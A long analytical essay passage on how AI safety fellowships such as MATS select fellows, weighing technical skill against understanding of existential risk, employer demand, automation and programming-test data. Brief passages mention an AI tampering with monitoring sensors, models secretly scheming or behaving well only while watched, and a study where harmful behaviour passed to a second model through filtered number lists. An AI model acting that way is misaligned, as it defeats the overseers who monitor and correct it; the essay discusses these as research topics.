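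He illustrates this with two invented graduates who enter a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. He produces some small results, feels encouraged and keeps his funding.

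Wentworth thinks people also turn away from hard problems before any funder gets involved. Carol, his third character, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She wonders for a moment whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. She usually doesn't need an excuse for doing so, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

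This complicates the case for selecting for understanding, because Alice understood her problem better than anyone else in the story, and she was the one who left. A fellowship that admitted more people like her might only produce more people who give up on technical research for good reasons. Wentworth wants recruits who can see a way into the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the skill of a physicist with a doctorate. He blames the shortage of such recruits on recruitment through effective altruism student groups, which in his view attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He has tried training people instead and has concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He therefore asks for more technical ability than most fellowships do, even though he distrusts quick results as a sign of value.

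Wentworth's critics defend some of the work he dismisses. In LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2024, one reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for problems on which people can make progress. The reviewer also thought he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth had praised, found his blanket dismissal silly and defended research on debate as vitally important. Another commenter partly agreed that working where progress is possible suits most young sciences, but argued that alignment is unusual because it has a deadline and depends on aspects of minds that nobody has yet conceived of.

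Wentworth assumes that researchers drift towards easy problems and links to other posts for the evidence. He also expects researchers who defend their work to be rationalising, which makes it hard for any defence to count as evidence against his view. More generous funding wouldn't necessarily stop the drift, since Alice leaves by choice once she sees that she is making no progress.

MATS has changed what it covers. One commenter counted about six mentors in an early cohort who worked on what it means for something to be an agent. The programme has since grown much larger, but the commenter counted only two such mentors among the five in a recent track called "Agency". This change supports Wentworth only if the newer subjects are less important. Another critic accused MATS of getting rid of nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people,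 and that MATS had consulted its selection committee and looked at feedback from past fellows before deciding. The critic then praised MATS as the best-run organisation he had come across, but still didn't accept deferring to a committee as an excuse.

### Curiosity about intelligence

A MATS mentor, apparently Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, would instead select people who are driven to understand very deeply how intelligence works, whether in the abstract or in neural networks. He thinks caring about existential risk is sometimes a good proxy for that drive, but that programmes shouldn't confuse the two. He argues that alignment needs deep scientific understanding, which people reach by following their curiosity over a long time. He has rejected the stronger claim that everyone will die unless researchers work out intelligence from first principles.

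At a recent MATS poster session, he thought a large majority of the projects were shallow. He conceded that nobody can finish deep scientific work in three months, but few of the projects seemed to be working toward it. During his own internship in 2017, under the researcher Owain Evans, he spent three months mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. He wrote a few blog posts and believes the internship pushed him to think more deeply afterwards, though he can't say how much credit it deserves.

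Even when a mentor wants careful thought, a fellow's career benefits more from a project that other people can easily judge. One mentor has therefore picked fellows who would be happy just to think. An applicant with no doctorate or coding skills who wanted to do this reported that it was incredibly difficult to find mentors offering it, and that most seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo similarly distinguishes organisations that hire people for research directions already laid out from those that encourage unusual thinking, which he considers the most productive.

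One of his critics replied that the vast majority of progress comes from engineering, in a broad sense that includes a lot of academic science. A more serious problem for him is Habryka's point about motives. A person who longs to know how intelligence works can satisfy that curiosity by building more of it, and an AI company will supply far more computing power than a safety non-profit can. Selecting for curiosity therefore helps a programme choose people who might make discoveries, but gives it little influence over where they make them.

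Habryka was fairly receptive. He said he had partly been thinking of whom he would hire at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and where he wants people who share its mission. He held his view much less strongly for the field as a whole, and said he could end up quite excited about a programme like MATS that aimed at an ambitious understanding of intelligence.

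## Why select for technical output?

Lermen and Ngo want fellows who can judge which directions are worth taking. One commenter who disagreed with Lermen thought the field had needed such people most in its early years, when somebody had to weigh rival alignment strategies. In the commenter's view, senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, so programmes should look for people who can carry them out.

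### More ideas than hands

Suppose a mentor has ten project ideas but time for only two. A fellow who runs experiments well can turn the third into a result. Bringing an eleventh idea helps only if it is better than the mentor's third, and few newcomers will have one that good.

Mentors want more help than they get. *MATS Mentor Selection* reports that in the winter 2024–25 round, they asked for nearly three times as many fellows as MATS had places. Because MATS pays the fellows, mentors spend some time on them but no money. The requests therefore show that mentors have work to hand out, but they are weak evidence of how valuable that work is.

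An idea can yield a useful paper without solving alignment, so the commenter could be right about the spare ideas even if critics are right that hardly any of them would solve it. The disagreement matters most when mentors share assumptions, because all ten of their ideas may then fail for the same reason. In that case, an idea from elsewhere could be worth more than any of the ten.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd disagrees that the field is short of ideas. He lists eight areas that he thinks could absorb more people, including AI control, scalable oversight and unlearning. If ideas turned out to be scarce, he would favour a "hits-based approach", backing many attempts in the hope that a few succeed spectacularly. That approach works better with fellows who think differently from one another than with fellows who are all good at carrying out someone else's plan.

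Kidd also told Haimes that mentorship is the main bottleneck in AI safety. In the short run, this favours fellows who can do good work with little supervision. In the longer run, the field needs more mentors, and MATS hopes its fellows will become mentors quickly. Mentors choose projects for other people, so they will need more than the ability to carry out a third-best idea.

### What a fellowship paper can contribute

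The same commenter argued that alignment research has become technically harder because researchers need complex training setups and infrastructure to keep up with more capable models. A critic agreed that this was true of some kinds of good alignment research but thought those kinds were very far from a majority, though neither gave a count.

One of the best-known fellowship papers, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues from Anthropic's Fellows Program, partly supports each of them. The researchers told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

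The researchers also tried this with a model that had learned to behave harmfully. Its number lists passed on some of the harmful behaviour to a second model trained on them, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. AI companies often train new models on text from older ones, and this result suggests that filtering out visibly bad text may not be enough. Companies can use that finding whatever the researchers believe about extinction.

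The researchers needed technical skill, mainly to design comparisons that ruled out other explanations. They didn't need large-scale infrastructure, since they ran many of the experiments on a small commercial model through its developer's ordinary training service. They also had experienced supervisors, including Sam Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who had supervised Ngo's internship. The paper therefore shows what skilled fellows can produce when a supervisor knows which odd behaviour is worth pursuing, but not how these fellows would have done without that guidance.

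One critic said that two other papers from the same round were not mainly about safety. The first showed that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. The second described a way to train models without human-labelled answers, which the critic thought was about as helpful to capabilities research as a project could be. A defender counted about a sixth of the projects as not primarily about safety and another sixth as useful for both safety and capabilities. They called this a good ratio, because research often changes direction and a few big successes justify the rest.

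Another defender did not necessarily expect junior people who wanted a job to stand up to a more experienced mentor. If that is right, a fellow who understands existential risk well may still finish a project that does nothing to reduce it. Understanding would help more at the start of the fellowship, if the fellow can choose between projects.

### Opinions that nothing has tested

The reply to Lermen about armchair theorists assumes that technical practice grounds people's opinions. Practice does this by showing people where they are wrong. For example, someone who had tested even one model for deception would know how long it takes to find out whether a strange answer is deception, a misread question or a bug in the scoring code, and would probably cut Ines's plan from forty models to three.

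However, experiments can only correct beliefs about things people can experiment on, which don't include a system able to take control. A researcher may judge today's models very well and still have no special insight into such a system.

Technical practice doesn't stop people from following research fashions either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, are frustrated by the influx of trainees into mechanistic interpretability. They complain that the trainees ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. These trainees could run experiments but hadn't read enough of the existing research.

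The grounding argument justifies a minimum of technical experience. It gives a programme no reason to prefer a brilliant programmer to a competent one.

### Tools and contracts

The commenter who wants fellows to carry out existing ideas also thinks that people can build useful research tools without caring about existential risk. The commenter responded to Habryka's steering argument by saying that safety organisations could make deals with such people and contract out the work.

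Kidd makes a similar distinction for employers. He thinks plenty of operations jobs, such as finance, legal work and marketing, don't require deep mission alignment, but that leaders and people who work independently benefit greatly from it. By the same reasoning, a tool builder with a clear specification would need mission alignment less than a researcher who chooses their own projects.

A safety organisation that can buy a tool under contract doesn't need a fellowship to produce it. At the rates MATS offered for autumn 2026, three months of pay and computing come to about $39,000 per fellow, before housing and meals. An organisation could use the same money to hire an engineer for the specific job. MATS would do better to spend it on someone likely to keep doing safety work afterwards, so applicants' motivation still matters. The need for tools is a good reason for safety organisations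 to hire people who don't worry about extinction, but a weaker reason to train them as researchers.

### Learning judgement at work

A short programme should select for what it can't teach. Kidd says many mentors believe people can learn strategy and research taste on the job, while Wentworth believes technical depth takes years of study. If both views are right, applicants need to arrive with technical ability and can learn the rest later.

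Kidd was giving his impression of what mentors think, and the claim is more plausible for some kinds of judgement than for others. On-the-job learning works best when mistakes show up quickly, as they do with research taste in small decisions but much less with strategy. A fellow who designs a bad experiment usually finds out within weeks, while a researcher who chooses an agenda that doesn't matter may not find out for years, and may be supervising other people by then.

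What to select for also depends on the job a fellow will take. In an early discussion of MATS, one commenter pointed out that people who join a team with a clear agenda can leave research strategy to its leaders, while independent researchers and founders have to work it out for themselves. So a fellow who plans to start an organisation has to learn strategy quickly, while one joining a large safety team can probably learn it slowly.

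### Recruiting people who don't already believe

In 2022, people in AI safety disagreed about how fast the field should grow. Kidd told Haimes about a memo from that time that opposed "mass movement building" and warned that weak recruits would dilute a young community and spread bad ideas. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside took a different approach that year in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts urging safety researchers to learn from how mainstream machine learning makes progress. On this approach, a good machine-learning researcher can contribute without first accepting any particular view about extinction.

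Oliver Zhang, a co-founder of MATS, left to start the Center for AI Safety with Hendrycks. In May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics and industry figures signed it, many of whom had never been part of the AI safety movement. Kidd notes that leading AI companies meanwhile grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. The comparison is limited because a young research field can't use products and revenue to judge new people, as a company can.

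MATS recruited more widely for summer 2023, advertising on Twitter and getting a mention on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected the average applicant to get somewhat weaker, but while applications were still open it had not seen a massive influx of people from these sources. Miles makes videos about AI safety, though, so many of his viewers already knew the arguments.

Academics were harder to reach. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A programme that ranked applicants by how worried they were would confirm that suspicion and lose people who could have told its fellows which methods already exist.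 The problem has since eased. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students.

Sceptics can also catch mistakes that believers miss. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They warn that people who worry about rogue AI may be too quick to see it in ambiguous results, especially when a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

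These points are a much stronger argument against selecting for belief in existential risk than against selecting for understanding of it. A sceptical academic could pass a fair test of understanding by explaining the case for existential risk and where they think it fails. A programme that used such a test would still lose some people, such as a security expert who has never read the arguments and sees no reason to do so before applying.

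### Should mentors have the last word?

The commenter who made most of these arguments originally thought MATS should defer to mentors almost completely. Kidd told Haimes that MATS relies on its chain of trust because nobody can directly assess how much good a piece of research will do. Mentors know what their projects require, and they lose a summer if they choose badly. They also want different things, so letting them choose produces a more varied cohort than a single standard would.

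The commenter later accepted that mentors may be short-sighted. If a fellow moves to capabilities research two years later, the mentor still has the paper. Habryka adds that large, growing organisations push programmes to produce "line-worker talent", although the field also needs people who can run things. Mentors who work at those organisations may be choosing future colleagues, and have less reason to think about jobs elsewhere.

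MATS could correct for this by choosing different mentors. Kidd says he filled the committee that advises on mentors with experts whom Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, would consult about its own grants. Haimes was worried that MATS was choosing mentors to suit its funder. Kidd denied it and said that MATS had not consulted the funder on these decisions for at least two and a half years. Even so, a committee that resembles the funder's own advisers will probably overlook the same things they do.

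MATS's selection data can't show whether mentors choose well, because the analyses of summer 2026 count an applicant as a success if at least one stream ranked them. Even a perfect admissions score by this standard would only predict which applicants mentors want. If mentors undervalue understanding of existential risk, applicants who have it will get scores that are too low.

### Asking for both

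MATS gets far more applicants than it can take, so it could require both skill and understanding. In 2023, Kidd described such an applicant as someone who knows what an introductory alignment course teaches, has technical research experience and is strongly motivated to reduce catastrophic risk. The podcast host Nathan Labenz said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, before the summer 2026 deadline, that in practice applicants needed some tangible research output to get in.

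Requiring fellows to understand existential risk lowers their average technical skill less if the two qualities tend to go together. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 120 places, and skill and understanding both follow a bell curve. If the programme takes the 120 most skilled applicants, their average skill is 1.98 standard deviations above that of all applicants. The table shows how that average changes if the programme selects only from the half of applicants with better understanding.

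| Correlation between skill and understanding | Fellows in the skills-only cohort who already meet the requirement | Average skill with the requirement | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16 of 120 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 60 of 120 | 1.67 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 104 of 120 | 1.94 | 0.05 |

When understanding of existential risk and technical skill usually occur in the same people, the requirement barely lowers the cohort's skill, but it changes only 16 of the 120 places. When people strong in one tend to be weak in the other, it replaces almost the whole cohort and lowers skill a great deal. The compromise is most attractive between these cases, where it replaces half the fellows and the loss of skill is moderate.

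MATS does not measure understanding directly, and its closest measure is the risk-ranking score. According to MATS, streams in summer 2026 ranked 15.1% of applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. Part of this gap arose because low scorers were less likely to pass the earlier stages, which suggests that agreement and skill are at least slightly correlated across the whole applicant pool.

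Among people who reached the streams, the skills composite and the risk-ranking score look almost unrelated. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one. The AUC was 67.8% for the composite alone, 61.2% for the risk-ranking score alone, and 70.5% for both together. If the two scores were unrelated, combining them would give about 71%, close to what MATS found. But the margin of error on the improvement over the composite runs from slightly below zero to about six points, so a moderate correlation would fit too. Most of these applicants had also been selected on the composite, which can hide a relationship that exists in the whole pool.

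MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that mentors who rated an admitted fellow highly on skill also tended to rate them highly on safety knowledge and mission alignment. Fellows who were strong in one area may really have been strong in the others, or a good impression in one area may have influenced the other ratings. These ratings therefore don't settle whether fellowships should select for technical output.

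MATS streams had plenty of all-rounders to choose from. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* looked at 791 late-stage applicants who had chosen the empirical track and found that 98 were above the median on at least four of five measures: the composite, CodeSignal, research taste, the risk-ranking score and the number of AI safety activities they listed. Streams ranked 43 of the 98 and passed over the other 55. The true number of all-rounders is probably higher, because about half the applicants never took the research-taste test and MATS counted a missing score as a failure to beat the median.

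So a modest requirement for understanding would probably reduce skill across MATS only slightly, unless real understanding relates to skill very differently than these rough measures do. The reduction in a single stream could be larger. A mentor who needs an unusual skill might have ten plausible applicants for one place, and a requirement that ruled out half would leave five. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five 1.16. MATS could let such mentors waive the requirement, much as the Sydney fellowship relaxes its own for specialists.

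## What do employers need, and is automation changing it?

Most fellows eventually need a job, so a programme has to consider whom employers want to hire. MATS has asked employers about this twice. For *Talent needs in technical AI safety* (yams, Jones, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2024), its staff held 31 interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and other experts in the winter and spring of 2024. The staff promised interviewees anonymity and reported what they took to be the consensus, without saying how many people held each view.

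### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorted people into three types. Connectors create new research agendas and use theory to choose experiments. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano. Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from each result and decide what to try next. MATS put Nanda and Hendrycks in this group, so an Iterator can have plenty of judgement. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do more good by communicating or by managing people and projects. MATS counts most of its own staff as Amplifiers.

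MATS's 2024 study gives these priorities for each kind of organisation:

| Where | What they wanted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators more than Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators more than machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers more than Iterators | A growing team needs managers |
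| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators more than Connectors | Funders preferred a few established directions |

Hardly anyone wanted to hire a Connector without a strong record. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, they replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because many "idea guys" didn't have very good ones. Several leaders of growing organisations had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. These leaders preferred candidates with good people skills and some familiarity with AI safety to those with firm opinions about strategy. A fellowship that aimed to meet these employers' needs would have little reason to look for applicants with their own views on how AI might go wrong.

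MATS decided to favour Iterators, who were the easiest to identify, train and place. It also decided not to select against Amplifiers. It put less weight on Connectors' short-term output, because Connectors need long conversations with experienced people before their ideas are worth much.

This reasoning relies heavily on what existing employers say they want. One commenter said that asking them how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Another critic argued that what employers need differs from what alignment research needs. In this critic's view, newcomers should do what experts ask if the experts know how to turn effort into progress, but otherwise the field needs newcomers who try something else. The critic's impression was that, a couple of years earlier, nearly all experts would have admitted that their own plans for alignment wouldn't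 work.

Kidd replied that the study described the jobs and grants that existed, not the ones that should exist. He said that misleading people about the market would help nobody, since newcomers who wanted to do theory would find few mentors, jobs or grants. He is right about that, and MATS changed the study's title to make its scope clearer. But MATS also used the description to decide whom to admit, and the critic's objection applies in full to that use.

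Kidd suggested that newcomers who want to explore could do a PhD, which gives them three to five years and often a fair amount of freedom. The critic looked at about a dozen professors on a list of possible supervisors and guessed that only one or two would really support open-ended work. Others might say they would to win the funding.

The types are only a rough guide. MATS warned that few people fit neatly into one, and that experienced researchers tend to acquire the skills of all three. In his reply to *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka says the best organisations seem to come from people who wrote a lot and developed a good model of the problem while running an organisation. Such people would be both Connectors and Amplifiers, and a programme with a separate quota for each type could miss them.

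### Too few supervisors

For the second study, John Teichman of MATS Research, the organisation behind the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, including some who worked on policy. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but many couldn't take on the promising juniors who applied, even when they had the money, because they had too few senior people to supervise them.

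A senior researcher who can spare eight hours a week for supervision can take two people who need four hours each, or eight who need one. Employers in this position value independence highly, and Teichman found that they mostly hired people who could set their own direction and contribute immediately. Some larger organisations did have room for more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

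A bad hire uses up supervision time that nobody can replace, so employers want a reference from someone who has worked with the applicant. Teichman found that a reference from a trusted colleague in AI safety counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

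References make a mentor's opinion matter long after the fellowship. A mentor who cares only about how well a fellow runs experiments will probably write little about whether the fellow understands what the experiments are for. Teichman recommends that mentors complete a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. His list is open-ended, but he doesn't mention understanding of existential risk.

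Leading AI companies also have jobs that few fellows can get. Their safety researchers test new ideas, and other staff build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The product jobs require years of software experience, and companies usually fill them from their own engineering teams. Outsiders have a better chance of getting a research role, especially if they have specific expertise, such as in testing language models, or strong mission alignment. Mission alignment can help even when a company has plenty of skilled applicants.

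Teichman presents his findings as impressions from interviews. He writes of "a majority" of technical organisations without giving the number, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. MATS also supplies candidates to many of them, so it has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route to hiring. He does report some views less convenient for MATS, including several employers' view that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week work trials instead, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

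### What happens when AI writes the code

Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks over two to five years. In a later comment, MATS said that AI companies still wanted Iterators but were increasingly looking for ones with extreme research taste, or for people who were part Connector.

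Employers may be wrong about this. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need. When a reader asked how well the study had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked. But some of the change had already happened. Teams at some leading companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were starting to let AI agents build entire features unaided.

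Teichman's interviewees also said that experienced engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did. Experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept the code and build on it until it is so tangled that someone has to rewrite it.

This complicates the idea that automation makes judgement more valuable and technical skill less so. An example with invented numbers shows why. An ordinary researcher spends one week designing a project, eight weeks building it and one week interpreting the results, and one project in five is worthwhile. A good chooser takes just as long, but two in five of their projects are worthwhile. A fast builder is no better at choosing projects but needs only four weeks to build each one. The table shows how many worthwhile results each researcher produces in 50 weeks.

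| | No AI tools | Tools cut everyone's building time by 75% | Tools cut it by 75% for the fast builder, 25% for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Good chooser | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Fast builder | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the tools help everyone equally, the good chooser pulls further ahead, because building takes up less of each project and being quick at it saves less time. If the tools mainly help people who can already engineer well, the fast builder overtakes the good chooser. Teichman's interviewees described something closer to the second case, but his interviews are about a year old, and tools that catch their own design mistakes would move things towards the first.

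Automation may well make writing code quickly less valuable and recognizing good code more valuable. Teichman includes engineering taste and the ability to check an AI's work among the skills that will matter more. Timed programming tests could therefore become worse at predicting who will be a good researcher, even if employers care about technical ability as much as ever.

AI could also take over the choice of projects. In a recruitment post from spring 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected full automation of AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, a fellow admitted for their research taste might have only a short time to use it before AI could do the same work. People would still have to decide what the AI systems should work on and whether to trust the results, but that might not require many people.

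A fellow who starts in early 2027 and takes a year's extension will be looking for a job in 2028, when employers may want something quite different from what they want now, so MATS would be wise not to select only for today's vacancies. But admitting people who can't do today's work would also be risky, because many researchers develop their judgement by running experiments. If AI agents run most of the experiments, juniors may have fewer chances to develop it, and organisations short of senior staff would then have even fewer people to promote.

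### Are there too many researchers?

Some people in the field think fellowships train too many researchers and too few people to manage them, run organisations and give out money. In 2026 the programmes will train far more researchers than people for other kinds of safety work. The number of researchers is still rising. Kairos, for example, expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round of SPAR.

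Employers want more researchers than other staff, so a ratio of seven or eight to one is less unbalanced than it looks. One of the people behind MATS's 2024 study said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. At that ratio, the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026 would need 400 to 500 Amplifiers. Only about 300 people are training for non-research work, which would leave the programmes 100 to 200 short. This estimate is rough because many SPAR participants are students who won't be looking for a job soon. Organisations can also promote managers from within or hire them from other industries, which MATS found they often did successfully.

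A small shortage of managers can hold up a lot of research. Someone from Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the 2024 study, saying that manager was the most important role the team was trying to fill. MATS replied that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a team needs far fewer managers than Iterators but loses much more when it can't find one. Recent graduates of training programmes may not be able to fill these jobs. Kairos and Constellation have started the Generator Residency for generalists, which could help fill junior roles sooner than senior ones.

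Kidd's figures suggest that the field has trouble absorbing people. In late 2025 he wrote that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing by 80% a year, but the number of employed researchers by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would grow about sixfold in eight years. Kidd wants it to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in that time, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. He admits that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest in arguing for more founders.

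He also thinks that the people most alert to catastrophic risk tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, whereas founders have to take chances and persuade investors. If so, a programme that selected strongly for concern about AI might admit fewer people able to start organisations. Kidd offers no data for this, and understanding the case for existential risk doesn't require a cautious temperament.

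Habryka agrees that more people should start organisations but wants them to have good strategic judgement first. A company that makes something useless usually runs out of customers, whereas an AI safety organisation can keep going for years without reducing any risk, so its founder needs an independent view of the problem. Habryka expects young founders without one to end up selling vaguely safety-related training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted AI safety. Habryka replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable and that many more start-ups would follow.

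The shortage of grantmakers is the easiest to express in dollars. Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion from its main donor to AI work in 2026, and said a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. It often hired fewer people than planned, and had extended the application deadline for this hiring round because too few people had applied.

One commenter found this hard to believe because another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, takes on temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The commenter could also name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving answered that some of those organisations might not meet its bar for extra funding, wanted money from other donors or were waiting for someone to review them. It also said new staff would spend much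 of their time working out what the field lacked and finding people to build it, which takes far longer than judging applications.

Coefficient Giving said that recent graduates could do the grantmaking job, and named four early-career hires who had done well. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, so part of the shortage may come from how few people Coefficient Giving is willing to consider. Research fellowships don't select for grantmaking, even though a grantmaker who spends $30 million on the wrong problem does more damage than a fellow who spends three months on it.

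### Judging research is not the same as understanding the risk

Lermen thinks understanding AI safety matters more than ever because AI can now do much of the work of carrying out research. Kidd partly agrees. In 2025 he defended mentors' focus on execution, but said they might start to value knowledge of AI safety strategy again as AI replaced or assisted Iterators.

But when Teichman's interviewees asked for judgement, they mostly meant research taste that doesn't depend on constant guidance. Someone can have that without being able to explain why AI might cause human extinction.

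Suppose two fellows want to study how to detect lying in language models. One has excellent research taste but has never thought about existential risk. She designs an experiment that gets a clear answer in six weeks, but it works only on models that haven't detected that they are being tested. The other understands that a dangerous system might behave well only while people are watching, and wants to study that, but his experiment can't distinguish real good behaviour from faked. A mentor could correct either of them, but the first would be easier to employ in the meantime.

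As with research strategy, the gap matters most for people who can't rely on a team's leaders to do the thinking, including founders, grantmakers and Connectors. Teichman comes closest to discussing existential risk when he recommends teaching fellows to ask which threat models are plausible, which research agendas address them and what those agendas assume. He treats this as part of a broad strategic perspective, separate from research taste.

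MATS also reported in its 2024 study that people in the field seemed to admire complete accounts of how advanced AI might lead to disaster, but that such accounts are very hard to get right and researchers often can't yet test them. Fellowships that select applicants by how well they set out the whole case might therefore give a fluent account more credit than it deserves.

Better tools wouldn't fix a proposal like the one from Ines, the hypothetical bank engineer. With capable agents, she might test all forty of her models for deception in a week and still not know who would use the results.

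## Do technical tests predict who does well?

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares fellows' scores on the programming test they took as applicants with the ratings their mentors later gave them. It covers cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, which ran between winter 2024–25 and winter 2026 and all used the same CodeSignal test. Applicants with high scores were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate high-scoring fellows any higher than other fellows.

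### The CodeSignal result

Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and MATS averages the four into an overall rating. In the table, the AUC for admission measures how well test scores separate accepted applicants from the rest, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The other figures are rank correlations between test scores and ratings. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put people in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

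| | Cohort 7.0 | Cohort 8.0 | Cohort 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for admission | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Fellows with a score and a rating | 57 | 70 | 71 |
| Correlation with overall rating | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| with domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| with research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| with AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| with mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 |

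Across the three cohorts combined, programming test scores had a correlation of about −0.09 with the overall rating, with a margin of error from −0.23 to +0.05. The test did no better at predicting research execution, which a programming test should be most likely to predict. MATS counted people who cheated as scoring zero, which would make the test look slightly better at predicting admission if mentors rejected most of them.

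MATS calls the correlations with the separate ratings small and inconsistent. That is fair for most of them, but the correlation with mission alignment is negative in all three cohorts. The pooled correlation is about −0.25, and the margin of error excludes zero. Someone who worries that fellowships admit skilled people who don't care about the risk could easily take this as confirmation.

### Why good coders may not stand out among fellows

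Mentors rate only people who got in, and those people's test scores vary less than the scores of everyone who applied. The narrower spread weakens correlations, an effect called range restriction. If a programme selects on the test score alone, the correlation among the people it admits is

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among admitted people divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Suppose r is 0.4 and selection halves the spread, so that u is 0.5. Then r' = 0.2 / √0.88 = 0.21. With 70 fellows the margin of error is about 0.23 either way, so a cohort could easily show no relationship at all.

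Scores at MATS probably didn't narrow that much. An AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 means the scores of accepted and rejected applicants overlapped a good deal. If scores follow a bell curve, the accepted group kept very roughly 85% to 95% of the full spread, and a correlation of 0.4 would drop only to between 0.35 and 0.38. Under the formula, narrowing also can't turn a positive correlation negative, so it wouldn't explain why two of the three overall correlations are negative.

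Selecting on several qualities at once can do both. Suppose 16 people apply, one for each combination of coding and understanding scores from 1 to 4, so the two scores are unrelated. The programme admits the six whose scores add up to at least 6.

| Coding score | Understanding scores of all applicants | Average | Understanding scores of those admitted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | nobody | – |
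| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 |

Among the six, better coders have worse understanding on average (a correlation of −0.5), because a strong coder could get in without the excellent understanding that a weak coder needed.

A MATS mentor might similarly accept an applicant with a mediocre test score because they have already run a good experiment, and that applicant may go on to earn as high a rating as the best coder in the cohort. Selecting applicants this way can make the test look less predictive among fellows than it is among all applicants. Suppose MATS takes the top 12% of applicants based on their overall case for admission, which correlates at 0.5 with test scores and 0.6 with performance as a fellow. If test scores and performance had a correlation of 0.2 among all applicants, the correlation among fellows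 would be −0.06. A correlation of 0.4 among all applicants would fall to 0.21 among fellows.

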